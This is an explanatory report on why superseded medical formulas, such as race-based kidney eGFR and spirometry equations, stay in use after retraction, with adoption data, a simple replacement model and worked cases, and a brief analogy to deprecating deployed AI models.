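# Why retracted medical defaults stay in use, and what this means for patching deployed AI

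## Defaults, retractions and how persistence is measured

In 2019 the College of American Pathologists surveyed 6,200 laboratories about the equation they used to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. Of those that reported such an estimate, 43% used a 2006 equation that a more accurate one had superseded in 2009. Another 23% used equations unsuited to the way laboratories now measure creatinine, the waste product in the blood used for the estimate (Miller, Kaufman and colleagues, *National Kidney Foundation Laboratory Engagement Working Group Recommendations*, 2022).

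Medicine depends on many fixed values, such as a formula in laboratory software or a threshold in an implanted device, and most of the people who rely on them never chose them. When an expert body withdraws its support for a value, each copy stays in use until somebody finds and changes it or it wears out. Developers of AI models now face a related problem, because customers build models into their own software and may keep using a version after its developer has stopped recommending it.

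### The vocabulary

A default is the value, formula or model that a system uses unless someone chooses otherwise. Defaults last partly because people favour what is already in place. *Nudging for Health*, an essay on public policy, describes how intensive care doctors tended to keep the preset air volume on mechanical ventilators, both before and after it was lowered. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a review of 18 studies, found that changing the default was the most consistently effective of the design changes tested in hospital record systems, though all but one of the studies had a moderate or serious risk of bias.

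In scientific journals, a retraction is the withdrawal of a paper. Because this report also covers equations and devices, it uses the term for any public withdrawal of support for a formula, setting, treatment or paper, whether because it was wrong or because something better replaced it. Narrower definitions leave out some of these cases. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* counted a reversal only where a medical society advised against something it had earlier recommended and put no new recommendation in its place. It found 11 reversals in a sample of 129 guidelines. Its definition would exclude the kidney equations, because a successor replaced each of them.

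A retraction leaves a default deprecated, meaning that it still works but those responsible for it no longer recommend it. Software engineers use the word in the same sense. *The Deprecation HTTP Response Header Field* (Dalal and Wilde, 2025), an internet standard for telling programs that an online service is being phased out, specifies that "the act of deprecation does not change any behavior of the resource". The warning discourages new users from depending on the service and encourages existing ones to move.

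AI developers add a second stage. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* calls a model deprecated when it still works but is not recommended, and retired once requests to it fail. Anthropic deprecated Claude Opus 4.5 on November 23, 2026, and has scheduled its retirement for January 22, 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations* uses "deprecation" for the whole process of retiring a model, and gives every model in that process a shutdown date. A superseded kidney equation has no such date and keeps returning plausible numbers for as long as the software runs.

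The installed base is all the copies or devices already in use when someone announces a correction. De-adoption means stopping a practice after evidence or guidance turns against it. Researchers have not settled on a name for this. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* (Niven, Mrklas and colleagues, 2015) found 43 terms in 109 publications, with "disinvest" and its variants appearing in 39% of them and "de-adopt" in 3%. *De-adoption and its 43 related terms* (Gnjidic and Elshaug, 2015) traces "disinvest" to industry, where it meant taking resources out of obsolete machinery. In health care it usually refers to moving money away from a treatment, so it fits formulas poorly, since a laboratory can drop an equation without changing its budget. *Defining and conceptualizing outcomes for de-implementation* (Prusaczyk, Swindle and Curran, 2020) notes that the factors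 that lead people to abandon a practice may differ from those that led them to adopt it.

This report also uses four terms from AI. An API is the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model that the provider runs. Version pinning means setting software to use one dated version of a model so that the model's behaviour does not change. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide strongly recommends it for production applications. A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing model further on new data. Open weights are model parameters that a developer publishes for anyone to download and run.

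### Three kinds of retraction

Some old defaults harm patients, such as tight glucose control, which uses insulin to hold a patient's blood sugar close to normal. Intensive-care units adopted it after a clinical trial showed a benefit, but a more rigorous trial later showed harm. Niven's 2015 doctoral thesis, *The De-adoption of Low-value Clinical Practices in Adult Critical Care Medicine*, followed American units through both results and found that practice changed notably after the first trial and comparatively less after the second, more rigorous one.

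Other defaults, such as the 2006 kidney equation, are only less accurate than their successors. According to the review *Kidney function estimation equations*, the 2009 equation had less bias and better precision, and more of its estimates fell within 30% of the directly measured filtration rate. *The Glomerular Filtration Rate* describes an earlier review of 12 studies in which, for North America, Europe and Australia, the 2009 equation did better only at filtration rates above 60 millilitres a minute (scaled to a standard body size). The older equation did better below 60, the range where most diagnosed kidney disease lies. The international guideline body KDIGO still told laboratories to report estimates from the 2009 equation, but a laboratory that mostly served kidney patients had some reason to delay the change.

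The 2021 retraction rested on ethical grounds. The 2006 and 2009 equations both contained a term for whether the patient was Black, which had improved accuracy in the data used to build them. Doctors and the public increasingly objected that race is a social category and not a biological one. A task force of two American kidney organisations then asked laboratories to replace both equations with a 2021 version without the term. Miller and colleagues explain that the new estimates generally run slightly lower for Black patients and slightly higher for everyone else. The task force described the new equation's performance as acceptable, which is a weaker claim than saying it was better, and accuracy data could not settle the matter for a laboratory director who disagreed with the change.

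These differences affect how much a delay matters. *Unpacking the complexities of de-implementing inappropriate health interventions* argues that the right pace of removal depends on the strength of the evidence and the size of the harm, so some practices should stop as quickly as possible and others can taper off over months. A chart of persistence would show the same figure for ten years of a slightly biased equation and ten years of a harmful treatment, although the amount of damage would be very different.

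*Re-conceptualizing implementation outcomes of health innovations as modes or attributes* distinguishes the outright rejection of a practice from its substitution by something people think is better. Substitution takes extra work. For the 2021 kidney equation, Miller and colleagues tell laboratories to test the new code and to keep new results off the trend line for old ones, because a change of formula could be mistaken for a change in the patient.

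### What a persistence figure counts

Estimates of how widely the 2021 kidney equation has been adopted depend on whether one counts laboratories or test reports. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, a review that opposes the change, gives figures for both. In March 2022, 30% of laboratories reported using the new equation and another 18% expected to adopt it by the end of the year, which would have made 48%. By late October, the new equation accounted for 70% of recent laboratory reports in a database of 167 million patients from the medical-records company Epic. Laboratory size explains much of the gap. Quest Diagnostics and Labcorp, which together handle over 40% of American test volume, had both converted by July. Epic's patients are not a random sample of the country, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but the pattern held into the following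 year. A 2023 survey cited in *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* found that 65.8% of laboratories had adopted the equation, still below the share of reports in Epic's database the previous autumn.

The share of institutions still using the old equation indicates how many decisions are outstanding, while the share of tests indicates how many patients get a result from it. The data source also matters, because a survey records what a laboratory says it does and a database records what it sent out. A provider of AI models would face the same choice between counting customers and counting requests, and the two figures could differ widely if a few customers were very large.

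Equipment that stays in place for years poses a separate difficulty, because new installations can change while existing ones do not. Current factory settings steer newly implanted defibrillators towards the safer programming that trials support, while devices implanted before those trials most likely do not use it, according to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*. A manufacturer that measured only new shipments could report near-complete success while many patients' devices still had the old settings.

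The crudest measure is whether use went down. Niven and colleagues coded 39 studies of de-adoption this way. Use fell in all 13 studies of an active effort to end a practice and in 23 of the 26 without one. These counts only weakly support Niven's conclusion in the thesis that waiting for published research to spread is the most common approach and the least successful, though the conclusion may well be right. If the three studies that showed no reduction had been distributed at random among the 39, all three would have fallen in the group without an active effort about 28% of the time. Also, in nine of the 13 active efforts a drug left the market, which made a fall in its use almost certain.

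A yes-or-no measure of de-adoption also hides how much of the old practice survives. In one of the studies in that review, doctors opened fewer narrowed heart arteries after a trial had found little benefit in stable patients, yet a considerable number of such patients still had the procedure. In another, referrals for vertebroplasty, the injection of cement into a fractured vertebra, fell after negative trials, but the proportion of referred patients who had it rose. Whether doctors appear to have been de-adopting vertebroplasty therefore depends on which measure is used.

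### A simple model of replacement

The gap between new and existing installations lends itself to a little arithmetic. The following model is illustrative and its numbers are invented.

Let S be the share of units still on the old default, where a unit may be a laboratory, a device or a customer's application. Each year a fraction r of the units wears out and new ones take their place. A share d of the new units still carries the old default. Meanwhile people correct existing units at a yearly rate p. Then

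dS/dt = r(d − S) − pS

The first term is turnover: departing units carry the old default in proportion S, and arriving units carry it in proportion d. The second term is correction in place. Setting the whole expression to zero gives the share at which the system settles:

long-run share = rd / (r + p)

The distance between the current share and that long-run share shrinks by half every ln 2 / (r + p) years.

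With r = 0.10, a tenth of the units turns over each year, and with p = 0.02, people correct existing units at 2% a year. If every new unit comes with the new default (d = 0), the old one eventually disappears, with a half-life of 0.693 / 0.12, or about 5.8 years. Its share takes about 19 years to fall from 100% to 10%. Without correction the half-life would be 6.9 years, so a 2% correction rate shortens it by only about one year.

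If 85% of new units still arrive with the old default, perhaps because nobody has changed the factory setting, the long-run share of units on the old default is 0.085 / 0.12, or about 71%. People keep correcting units every year, but the share no longer falls, because for every 100 units in use, 8.5 new ones arrive each year with the old default, while about 7.1 that carry it wear out and people correct another 1.4.

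With r at 0.10 and every unit on the old default at the start, other values give the following results.

| New units on the old default (d) | Yearly correction rate (p) | Share on the old default after 10 years | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.02 | 80% | 71% |
| 0.85 | 0.20 | 32% | 28% |
| 0 | 0.02 | 30% | 0% |
| 0 | 0.20 | 5% | 0% |

In the middle two rows, correcting existing units ten times as fast and cleaning up all the new ones give nearly the same result after a decade. Faster correction does more at first, leaving 68% of units on the old default after two years, compared with 79% for cleaning up new units. This early difference is what matters if the default is harmful. But faster correction levels off at 28%, because new units keep arriving with the old default.

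The equation leaves out imitation. If hospitals copy their neighbours, p starts low and rises as more of them switch, so the decline starts slowly and then speeds up. The equation also leaves out deadlines. When Anthropic retires a model on the platforms it operates, all requests to it there fail, so S drops to zero regardless of r and p. Using a single value of p means assuming that all units are equally easy to reach, but people probably correct the easy ones first and the last few take much longer than a constant rate implies.

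The equation also assumes that a corrected unit stays corrected. A technician could undo the change by reinstalling old software or resetting a device, and there is little research to help estimate how often this happens. Of the 109 publications that Niven and colleagues reviewed, two dealt with keeping an abandoned practice from coming back.

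## The kidney function equation in laboratory software

The glomerular filtration rate is the speed at which the kidneys filter blood. Doctors can measure it by injecting a marker substance and following how fast the kidneys clear it, but in routine care they rely on an estimate (eGFR) that laboratory software calculates from creatinine. Muscles produce creatinine and the kidneys remove it, so a high level in the blood suggests slow filtration. The eGFR is expressed in millilitres a minute for a body of standard size. American laboratories run more than 250 million creatinine tests a year, according to *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*. In the 2019 survey, 92% of laboratories reported an eGFR.

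Doctors compare the estimate with fixed thresholds. An eGFR below 60 for more than three months counts as chronic kidney disease. International guidelines recommend referral to a kidney specialist below 30, and American patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below. The estimate is rough for such sharp cut-offs. Miller and colleagues, in their 2022 guidance to laboratories on changing equations, put 80% to 90% of estimates within 30% of the measured rate. For a patient with a measured rate of 60, that range is 42 to 78.

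### The 2021 formula and a worked case

The 2021 equation takes its name, CKD-EPI, from the research group that developed it, the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration. It applies to adults and needs only creatinine, age and sex:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

Scr is the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The constant κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. "Min" takes the smaller of the two values in its brackets and "max" the larger, so at most one of the two factors differs from 1. As creatinine rises, the estimate falls steeply when creatinine is above κ and much more gently when it is below.

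Suppose a 50-year-old man has a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL. Dividing 1.5 by 0.9 gives 1.667, so the "min" factor is 1 and the "max" factor is 1.667^−1.200, or 0.542. The age factor is 0.9938^50, or 0.733. Multiplying 142 by both gives 56.4, which the laboratory reports as 56.

The 2009 equation has the same form with slightly different constants, plus a term that raises the estimate by 15.9% if the patient is Black. It gives this man 53.5 without the race term and 62 with it. If he is Black, switching equations lowers his estimate from 62 to 56, across the threshold for kidney disease, although his kidneys have not changed. If he is not Black, his estimate rises from 53.5 to 56 and stays below the threshold.

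However, many laboratories were not using the 2009 equation. The 2006 equation came from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study, and its developers did not intend it to give exact figures above 60. Miller and colleagues report results under all three equations, including these for patients aged 50.

| Patient | Creatinine (mg/dL) | 2006 equation | 2009 equation | 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
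| Black man | 1.5 | above 60 | 62 | 56 |
| Man who is not Black | 1.5 | 50 | 54 | 56 |
| Black woman | 1.0 | above 60 | 76 | 69 |
| Woman who is not Black | 1.0 | 59 | 66 | 69 |

The woman in the last row crosses the threshold in the opposite direction, but only if her laboratory is switching from the 2006 equation. The same correction can therefore have different effects at two hospitals, depending on how outdated each hospital's previous equation was.

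### How far the new equation has spread

The 2019 survey found that only 34% of laboratories used the 2009 equation. Another 43% used the 2006 equation, and the remaining 23% used formulas such as the original 1999 version of the MDRD equation. Researchers had re-expressed that version in 2006 to suit standardised creatinine tests, so a laboratory that adopted the new tests but kept the old constants was entering results on one scale into a formula built for another.

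The 2021 equation spread much faster. The kidney task force recommended it on September 23, 2021. In March 2022, the College of American Pathologists surveyed laboratories and found that 76.9% of respondents knew of the new equations and 30.3% had adopted the creatinine one, according to the American Medical Association's *Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care*. In six months, adoption had come close to the share the 2009 equation reached in a decade, although the two surveys may not have reached the same laboratories.

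*Retaining Race* reports that 18% of laboratories expected to follow by the end of 2022, but that figure may be too low. ARUP Laboratories (2022), whose chief medical officer, Jonathan Genzen, co-wrote the survey report, gives 32%. That would have brought the total to about 62%, which is closer to the 65.8% that the College found in March 2023. The National Kidney Foundation of Michigan's *A Vision for Laboratory Testing for Chronic Kidney Disease in Michigan* (2026) still used the 2023 figure to describe laboratories nationally.

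In January 2025 the Michigan group also began its own survey of hospital laboratories, sending it to 103 and hearing from 42 (41%). Of the 38 that answered the question about equations, five (13%) had not adopted the 2021 version more than three years after the recommendation. If the other 65 laboratories had all switched, the share still not using it would be 5%, and if none had, it would be 68%. Neither extreme is likely, but a laboratory that has neglected its equation may well ignore a survey about it, so 13% is more likely to be too low than too high. The national surveys may have the same bias, since ARUP's account gives percentages of respondents but no response rate.

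Adoption was further along when counted by tests, partly because a few very large laboratories switched during 2022. Eneanya's *Race and eGFR*, a set of slides that includes a talk by Paul Palevsky of the Veterans Health Administration, gives the dates. Labcorp switched on February 28, 2022, Quest Diagnostics on July 11, ARUP on August 15 and Mayo Clinic Laboratories on August 23. Labcorp, the fastest of these, took five months. ARUP took almost eleven, although Genzen also chaired the College committee that was urging other laboratories to switch.

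### What a switch involves

Switching from the 2009 equation to the 2021 one changes only the constants, and Miller and colleagues describe the reprogramming as relatively simple. Most of the delay comes from the other work that switching requires. In *CAP Survey Sees Labs Aware of New Kidney Function Equations* (Bonislawski, 2022), Genzen says that a laboratory has to validate the equation and build it into both its own information system and the hospital's records. A large reference laboratory must also give its customer laboratories time to adapt their systems, and at many hospitals a medical board has to approve the change. More than half of the laboratories that had not switched by March 2022 did not know when they would.

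Programmers usually receive the equation change as a request in a queue. The National Kidney Foundation's laboratory group distributes a sample IT ticket that laboratories can adapt and submit.

The programmers then have to get the "min" and "max" terms right. Miller and colleagues suggest writing the formula as four separate equations, for men and women with creatinine above or below κ, and testing it at and just above the points where the equation changes. Suppose a programmer applied the exponent −1.200 everywhere. Patients with high creatinine would still get correct results, so a test on typical kidney patients would miss the error. But a 20-year-old man with a creatinine of 0.6 mg/dL would get an eGFR of 204 instead of 142.

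The test's name and code also have to change. Most laboratories used to print two estimates for each adult, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, and the doctor chose between them. The 2021 equation produces a single estimate, with a new name and its own code in LOINC (Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes), a shared system that lets computers recognise the same test from different laboratories. New codes normally take at least six months. *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, by staff of the National Kidney Foundation, reports that the foundation obtained these within days, before the end of September 2021. Otherwise, laboratories might have finished their programming before they had a standard way to label the result.

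Keeping old and new results off the same trend line leaves a break in each patient's record. Laboratories could print both values for a while, so that doctors could see how much of a change came from the formula. Miller and colleagues advise against this, because several results may confuse people and would prolong the use of the race-based calculation. But a doctor following a patient through the switch then has no overlapping values to compare, unless someone recalculates the old ones.

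Finally, the laboratory has to tell people about the change. The guidance lists pharmacists, who adjust drug doses to the eGFR, as well as dietitians, transplant services and researchers running trials. It also suggests reassuring patients that their kidneys have not changed. The National Kidney Foundation supplies a model announcement with a blank for the date. Cleveland Clinic Laboratories' *Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (eGFR) Updates*, a notice to the hospital's doctors, announced a move from the 2006 equation straight to the 2021 one on February 26, 2022, and an increase in the highest reportable value from 60 to 150. Doctors who had previously seen only that a patient was above 60 would now see a number and could track any decline.

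### Where old formulas survive

A laboratory can truthfully report in a survey that it has switched equations while some of its results still come from an old one. *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough* (Cusick, Chertow and colleagues, 2024) examined this at Stanford Health Care, which introduced the 2021 equation on December 1, 2021. The researchers recalculated stored estimates with each common equation and assigned every result to the equation that came closest. The new equation took nine months to reach 90% of use across Stanford's hospitals and clinics. From the switch to September 2023, 87% of visits used the new equation, 5% used the 2009 equation, 4% used the MDRD equation, and the rest were unclear.

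Those leftovers include visits from the transition months, and some may have been assigned to the wrong equation, because the two equations give nearly the same result for many patients. But the method assigned 0% of pre-switch visits to the 2021 equation, so it does not seem to have confused the two often.

Compact analysers may account for part of the remainder, though the Stanford study does not trace it. Emergency departments use them to get results quickly, and cancer clinics use them to check whether a drug dose is safe. The Washington State Department of Health's *Laboratory Stewardship in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) says these analysers usually have older equations such as MDRD built into their software. Changing the formula in the laboratory's central system does not update them. The 50-year-old Black man in the worked case could therefore get "above 60" in the emergency department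 and 56 from the main laboratory on the same day, from the same creatinine level. Spirometers, which test lung function, have the same problem with built-in equations.

Other laboratories responded to the criticism of race-based medicine by deleting the race term, or only the race labels on the report, and keeping the rest of the old formula. The Washington department warns that neither change meets the new standard. The researchers who built the 2021 equation refitted all its constants without race, which shifted estimates for both Black and non-Black patients. Deleting the term from the 2009 equation lowers estimates for Black patients and leaves other patients' estimates unchanged. The man in the example would get 54, compared with 62 with the term and 56 under the new equation. Miller and colleagues point out that lowering estimates only for Black patients could lead to earlier treatment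 for kidney disease, but could also lead doctors to reduce doses of chemotherapy or antibiotics unnecessarily.

Laboratories in British Columbia were already using the 2009 equation without the race term when Chen and Shi (2024) compared it with the refitted 2021 version. The 2021 equation put 11.86% of people in a different stage of kidney disease, mostly moving them from the mildest stage with an eGFR below 60 to the next milder stage. A report from either equation would show a single eGFR with no mention of race, so a doctor could not tell which equation had produced it.

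This is why the Washington department treats the result code, LOINC 98979-8, as the only criterion that confirms a switch. A hospital's data staff can search for the code attached to each eGFR and find every source that lacks it, including the small analysers. This is easy, and far better than asking the laboratory. But someone has to attach the code to the calculation, and the Michigan group found that health systems and insurers complained of wrong or missing links between laboratory software and medical records. A laboratory could in principle update the code without changing the formula. Recalculating a sample of results, as Cusick and colleagues did, would catch that mistake. The two checks work best together, since recalculation is less useful for patients whose results are almost the same under both formulas.

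### Mandates and corrected waiting times

Most American laboratories were advised to change equations but faced no penalty if they did not. The National Kidney Foundation's *U.S. Laboratories Endorse Race-Free Equations* lists professional societies that backed the change, including the College of American Pathologists, but these societies let each laboratory decide when to make it.

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs nearly 1,300 health care facilities, required all its laboratories to adopt the new equation by April 1, 2022 (List, Palevsky and colleagues, 2023, *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*). Its Pittsburgh centre had done so within 30 days of the equation's publication. Around the time of the deadline, the national survey found 30.3% adoption. List and colleagues do not say when the last laboratory complied, so the order's success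 is hard to judge.

The national transplant network went further and corrected some of the old equation's past effects. In mid-2022 it barred transplant programmes from using race-based estimates to decide who qualified for a kidney. That protected new candidates, but people already on the list could have lost months or years of waiting time. For example, a Black man of 50 with a creatinine of 3.7 mg/dL has an eGFR of 21 under the 2009 equation, which is too high for him to start building up waiting time, and 19 under the 2021 equation, which is low enough.

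In December 2022 the network therefore told every kidney programme to find the Black candidates whose qualifying dates the old equation had affected, and gave them until January 3, 2024. Programmes had to work out whether each person would have qualified earlier and, if so, apply to the network to change their waiting time. They also had to write to their registered candidates about the review, contact them again to say whether they were eligible for an adjustment, and attest that they had finished. Late in 2023 the veterans' transplant centres were on track to meet the deadline.

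This kind of repair requires old creatinine results, with dates, to find the day a patient would have qualified, and a list of the people affected. Transplant programmes have that list because they register every candidate. Nobody holds a comparable list of patients who received a different drug dose because of the 2009 equation.

### The dispute over accuracy and haste

*Retaining Race*, a 2023 review by Paul Williams of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, argues that the old equation should have stayed in use. Its main argument is that the race term made estimates match directly measured filtration more closely, whether race is a biological or a social category. Black Americans have higher average creatinine at the same measured filtration rate, which Williams attributes largely to greater average muscle mass.

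The best evidence for the review's case is its figures on bias, the median gap between estimated and measured filtration. For patients who are not Black, the 2009 equation was too high by 0.5 and the 2021 equation is too high by 3.9. For Black patients, the 2009 equation was too high by 3.7 and the 2021 equation is too low by 3.6. So the 2021 equation's bias is about as large as before for Black patients, but in the other direction, and clearly larger for everyone else. The difference between the two groups' biases has grown from 3.2 to 7.5.

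Small shifts near a threshold affect many people. Williams cites a projection that 5.51 million American adults who are not Black would lose a diagnosis of kidney disease, while 434,000 Black adults would gain one. He also cites an Italian study of patients who lost the diagnosis under the 2021 equation. They died at a rate close to that of people whom both equations classed as having kidney disease, and about six times the rate of people whom neither did. This is weaker evidence against the 2021 equation if the comparison did not adjust for age, because among people who are not Black, that equation tends to raise estimates proportionally more in older people, who die at higher rates anyway. The size of the effect also varies by population. In a multi-ethnic European group, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found that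 the 2009 and 2021 equations agreed on who had kidney disease in about 99% of cases.

Williams also argues that the task force moved too fast, making the removal of race a precondition and shutting off debate by pushing for immediate adoption. The National Kidney Foundation's staff describe a longer process, in which the task force compared 26 approaches, narrowed them to five and weighed accuracy alongside factors such as availability and the consequences for care. Miller and colleagues interpreted "immediately" as promptly, within each laboratory's capabilities. The pace of adoption fits their reading, since a third of the laboratories surveyed in March 2023 had still not switched. But a gradual rollout does not answer Williams's charge that the task force decided in advance to remove race.

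Defenders of the change mostly give reasons other than accuracy. Eneanya, a kidney specialist, objects that the old equations left clinicians to judge a patient's race from physical appearance and did not account for people of mixed race. Miller and colleagues add that if every laboratory used the same equation, a patient's result would not depend on which laboratory ran the test. Williams would prefer separate equations for Black patients and everyone else, which have almost no bias in either group, but someone would still have to assign each patient a race, so these equations would not meet Eneanya's objection.

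Both sides might accept an equation that adds a second blood marker, cystatin C. The 2021 equation combining it with creatinine is more accurate than creatinine alone and narrows the difference between Black patients and others without using race. The task force recommended wider use of it in the same report, yet only 3.4% of surveyed laboratories had adopted it by March 2022 and 7.3% a year later. Most laboratories could adopt the creatinine-only equation by editing software, but the combined equation also requires a cystatin C test. In 2019, only 2% of American respondents ran that test in-house, and Williams puts the extra cost at $18.75 a sample.

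### Whether referrals changed

Supporters of the new equation expected it to bring Black patients to kidney specialists sooner. Cusick and colleagues tested this at Stanford using the records of 547,194 adults from January 2019 to September 2023. They projected the referral trend from before the switch and compared it with actual referrals afterward, adjusting for changes in appointment waiting times.

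As expected, the estimates fell by an average of 10% for Black patients, and 18% of those patients' results moved to a more severe stage. Referrals, however, did not rise. There were 34 per 10,000 Black patients each quarter with the new equation, compared with a predicted 38 without it. Specialist visits were almost the same, at 188 with the new equation and a predicted 189 without it.

The title of the study, *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough*, is a stronger claim than this result supports. Only 5% of the patients were Black, and the change in their referrals could have been anything from a 43% fall to a 23% rise, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also covered a single health system during a pandemic, and the median wait for a specialist there grew from 32 days in 2019 to 100 in 2023.

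The study's data suggest a simpler reason why little happened. More than half of the stage changes among Black patients were between the two mildest stages, both above 60, where doctors would seldom refer anyone based on eGFR alone. Only 6% of these changes crossed 30, the level at which guidelines recommend referral, or about 1% of all results for Black patients. Cusick and colleagues did not examine drug doses or transplant eligibility, which can depend on a few points of eGFR.

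## Race-specific equations in spirometers

In April 2023, nineteen months after the kidney task force made its recommendation, the American Thoracic Society, the professional society for American lung doctors, withdrew its support for race-specific equations in breathing tests. *ATS Publishes Official Statement on Race, Ethnicity and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* recommends one average equation for all patients instead. The arithmetic of this change is as simple as it was for kidneys, but the old equations have been harder to remove because employers and governments use breathing tests to decide who can do certain jobs and who receives disability payments.

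### From a breath to a percentage

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out, and how fast. The patient breathes in fully and then blows as hard as possible into a mouthpiece. The device records the total volume, called the forced vital capacity (FVC), and the volume that comes out in the first second, called FEV1.

Litres alone reveal little, because tall people have larger lungs and everyone loses capacity with age. The software therefore uses a reference equation to predict what a healthy person of the same age, sex and height would blow, and compares the two:

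percent predicted = 100 × measured volume / predicted volume

The spirometer also calculates a lower limit of normal, the value that only 5% of healthy people fall below. If healthy values follow a bell curve, this limit is the predicted volume minus 1.64 standard deviations.

The Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international research group, published equations in 2012 that also took account of race. *Strategies for the Management of a Pulmonary Function Laboratory* lists four race-specific versions, for White, Black, North East Asian and South East Asian patients, and a fifth called GLI Other. The replacement, GLI Global, came out in 2022 and is a weighted average of the race-specific equations, according to *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024*. It is "race-neutral" only in the sense that nobody has to choose an equation by the patient's race.

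Suppose a Black man of about 50 has an FEV1 of 2.45 litres, and a White man of the same age and height has an FEV1 of 2.85. The predicted values and limits below are rounded and illustrative, and they leave out the real equations' correction for skew.

| Patient | Equation | Predicted FEV1 (litres) | Lower limit (litres) | Percent predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black man, 2.45 litres | 2012, Black | 3.20 | 2.41 | 77% | Normal |
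| Black man, 2.45 litres | GLI Global | 3.50 | 2.68 | 70% | Abnormal |
| White man, 2.85 litres | 2012, White | 3.75 | 2.93 | 76% | Abnormal |
| White man, 2.85 litres | GLI Global | 3.50 | 2.68 | 81% | Normal |

The 2012 equations classify the man who blew less air as normal and the man who blew more as abnormal, while GLI Global reverses both classifications.

Such reversals are common. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (Vyas, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied both sets of equations to 24,662 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. With GLI Global, at least one of the two volumes changed from normal to abnormal in 19.2% of Black patients, and from abnormal to normal in 15.0% of White patients.

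### Whether the new equation is more accurate

*From Recommendation to Reality* (Vyas and Levy, 2026) points out that lung function, unlike kidney function, has no independent standard that could show which equation is right. The spirometer already measures the volume, and the dispute is about what volume a healthy person should have.

In reference surveys, healthy Black Americans have lower average lung volumes than healthy White Americans of the same height. If polluted air, poor housing and dangerous work cause the difference, a race-specific equation treats damage as normal. If body proportions or ancestry cause it, a single equation will label some healthy Black people as ill and miss disease in some White people. Both sets of causes probably contribute. The *Pediatric Pulmonology* review accepts that genetic ancestry affects lung function, but says that race is a poor substitute for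 it and that environment matters too.

Researchers have instead asked which equation better predicts illness and death. *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation* (Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which race-neutral equations did at least as well as race-specific ones. A large 2024 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* found that the two predicted symptoms, new disease and death about equally well. Including race gains little, which is a reason to leave it out. But the comparison tested how well each equation ranks people from healthier to sicker, so it can't show where the normal range should end.

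The Massachusetts study looked at that boundary more directly. If GLI Global is correct in newly classifying some Black patients as abnormal, their lung function should decline like that of other patients with abnormal results. Their FEV1 fell by 2.06% a year, compared with 1.89% for Black patients whom both equations classified as abnormal and 1.59% for those whom both classified as normal. These rates fit the prediction, but the differences were not statistically significant, and FVC did not show the same pattern. Vyas and Levy later cited the study as evidence that the newly abnormal patients decline faster, but it does not establish this.

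According to UCSF Health's *New ATS Recommendation*, the society's experts ended a 2021 workshop without enough consensus for a recommendation and needed nearly two more years of discussion to agree.

### How many laboratories have switched

Brems and colleagues surveyed lung specialists between February and May 2024. Of the 63 who answered a question about which equation their laboratory used, 54% said race-neutral, 30% said race-specific, and 16% did not know. Only 66 of the 231 doctors who received the survey replied (29%), and 95% of those worked in academic settings.

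They also cite a survey of 47 division directors, conducted six months after the recommendation, in which 66% of institutions had already switched. The later survey's lower figure of 54% doesn't mean that laboratories went back. Each estimate has a margin of error of at least 12 percentage points, and leaving out the doctors who did not know raises the 54% to 64%.

This appears as fast as the uptake of the kidney equation, which reached 66% of laboratories in 18 months, but the kidney surveys covered a much wider range of laboratories, and academic centres tend to adopt such changes first. Vyas and Levy suspect that the national rate for lung equations is lower than the survey found. According to the summary of a May episode of the NEJM podcast *Intention to Treat* (2026), most American hospitals still use race-corrected spirometers, though it gives no figure.

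Opposition from academic specialists is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Just 9% of respondents in the 2024 survey wanted to keep using only race-specific equations, whereas most clinicians in a 2021 survey had favoured them. Doctors whose laboratories had already switched had about five times the odds of supporting race-neutral equations. Brems and colleagues take this as a sign that others will come to like the change, but laboratories may equally have switched where doctors already supported it.

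Support was also more common than understanding. The survey included two questions on how percent predicted would compare between a Black and a White patient of the same age, sex and height, one using race-specific equations and the other using a race-neutral equation. Only 51% of those who answered got both right.

### What the equipment allows

A laboratory can select GLI Global only if its spirometer software includes it. When the British professional body for lung technicians endorsed the equation in June 2025, it warned that availability would vary between devices and allowed GLI Other as a fallback, according to Respiratory Futures' *ARTP releases new race neutral position statement* (2025). Harvard Public Health's *Researchers tried to fix a racist lung test. It got complicated* reports that Boston Medical Center made the change as part of an equipment upgrade. Its previous software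 had sorted patients into four racial groups and automatically lowered the threshold for normal lung function for Black and Asian patients. A hospital that waits for new equipment relies on turnover to remove the old equations.

Staff may not use the equation even when it is installed. The latest version of spirometry software from Numed, a British supplier, includes GLI Global, according to its *GLI Global User Guide for SpiroConnect and Intelligent Integration Interface*. Staff can select the equation for all patients in the settings, or select it at the start of each test. To select it for a test, they change the prediction set from GLI 2012 to GLI Global and the patient's ethnic origin to "Race Neutral". If someone skips that step, the software will presumably use the 2012 equation, and the report will still show a plausible percentage.

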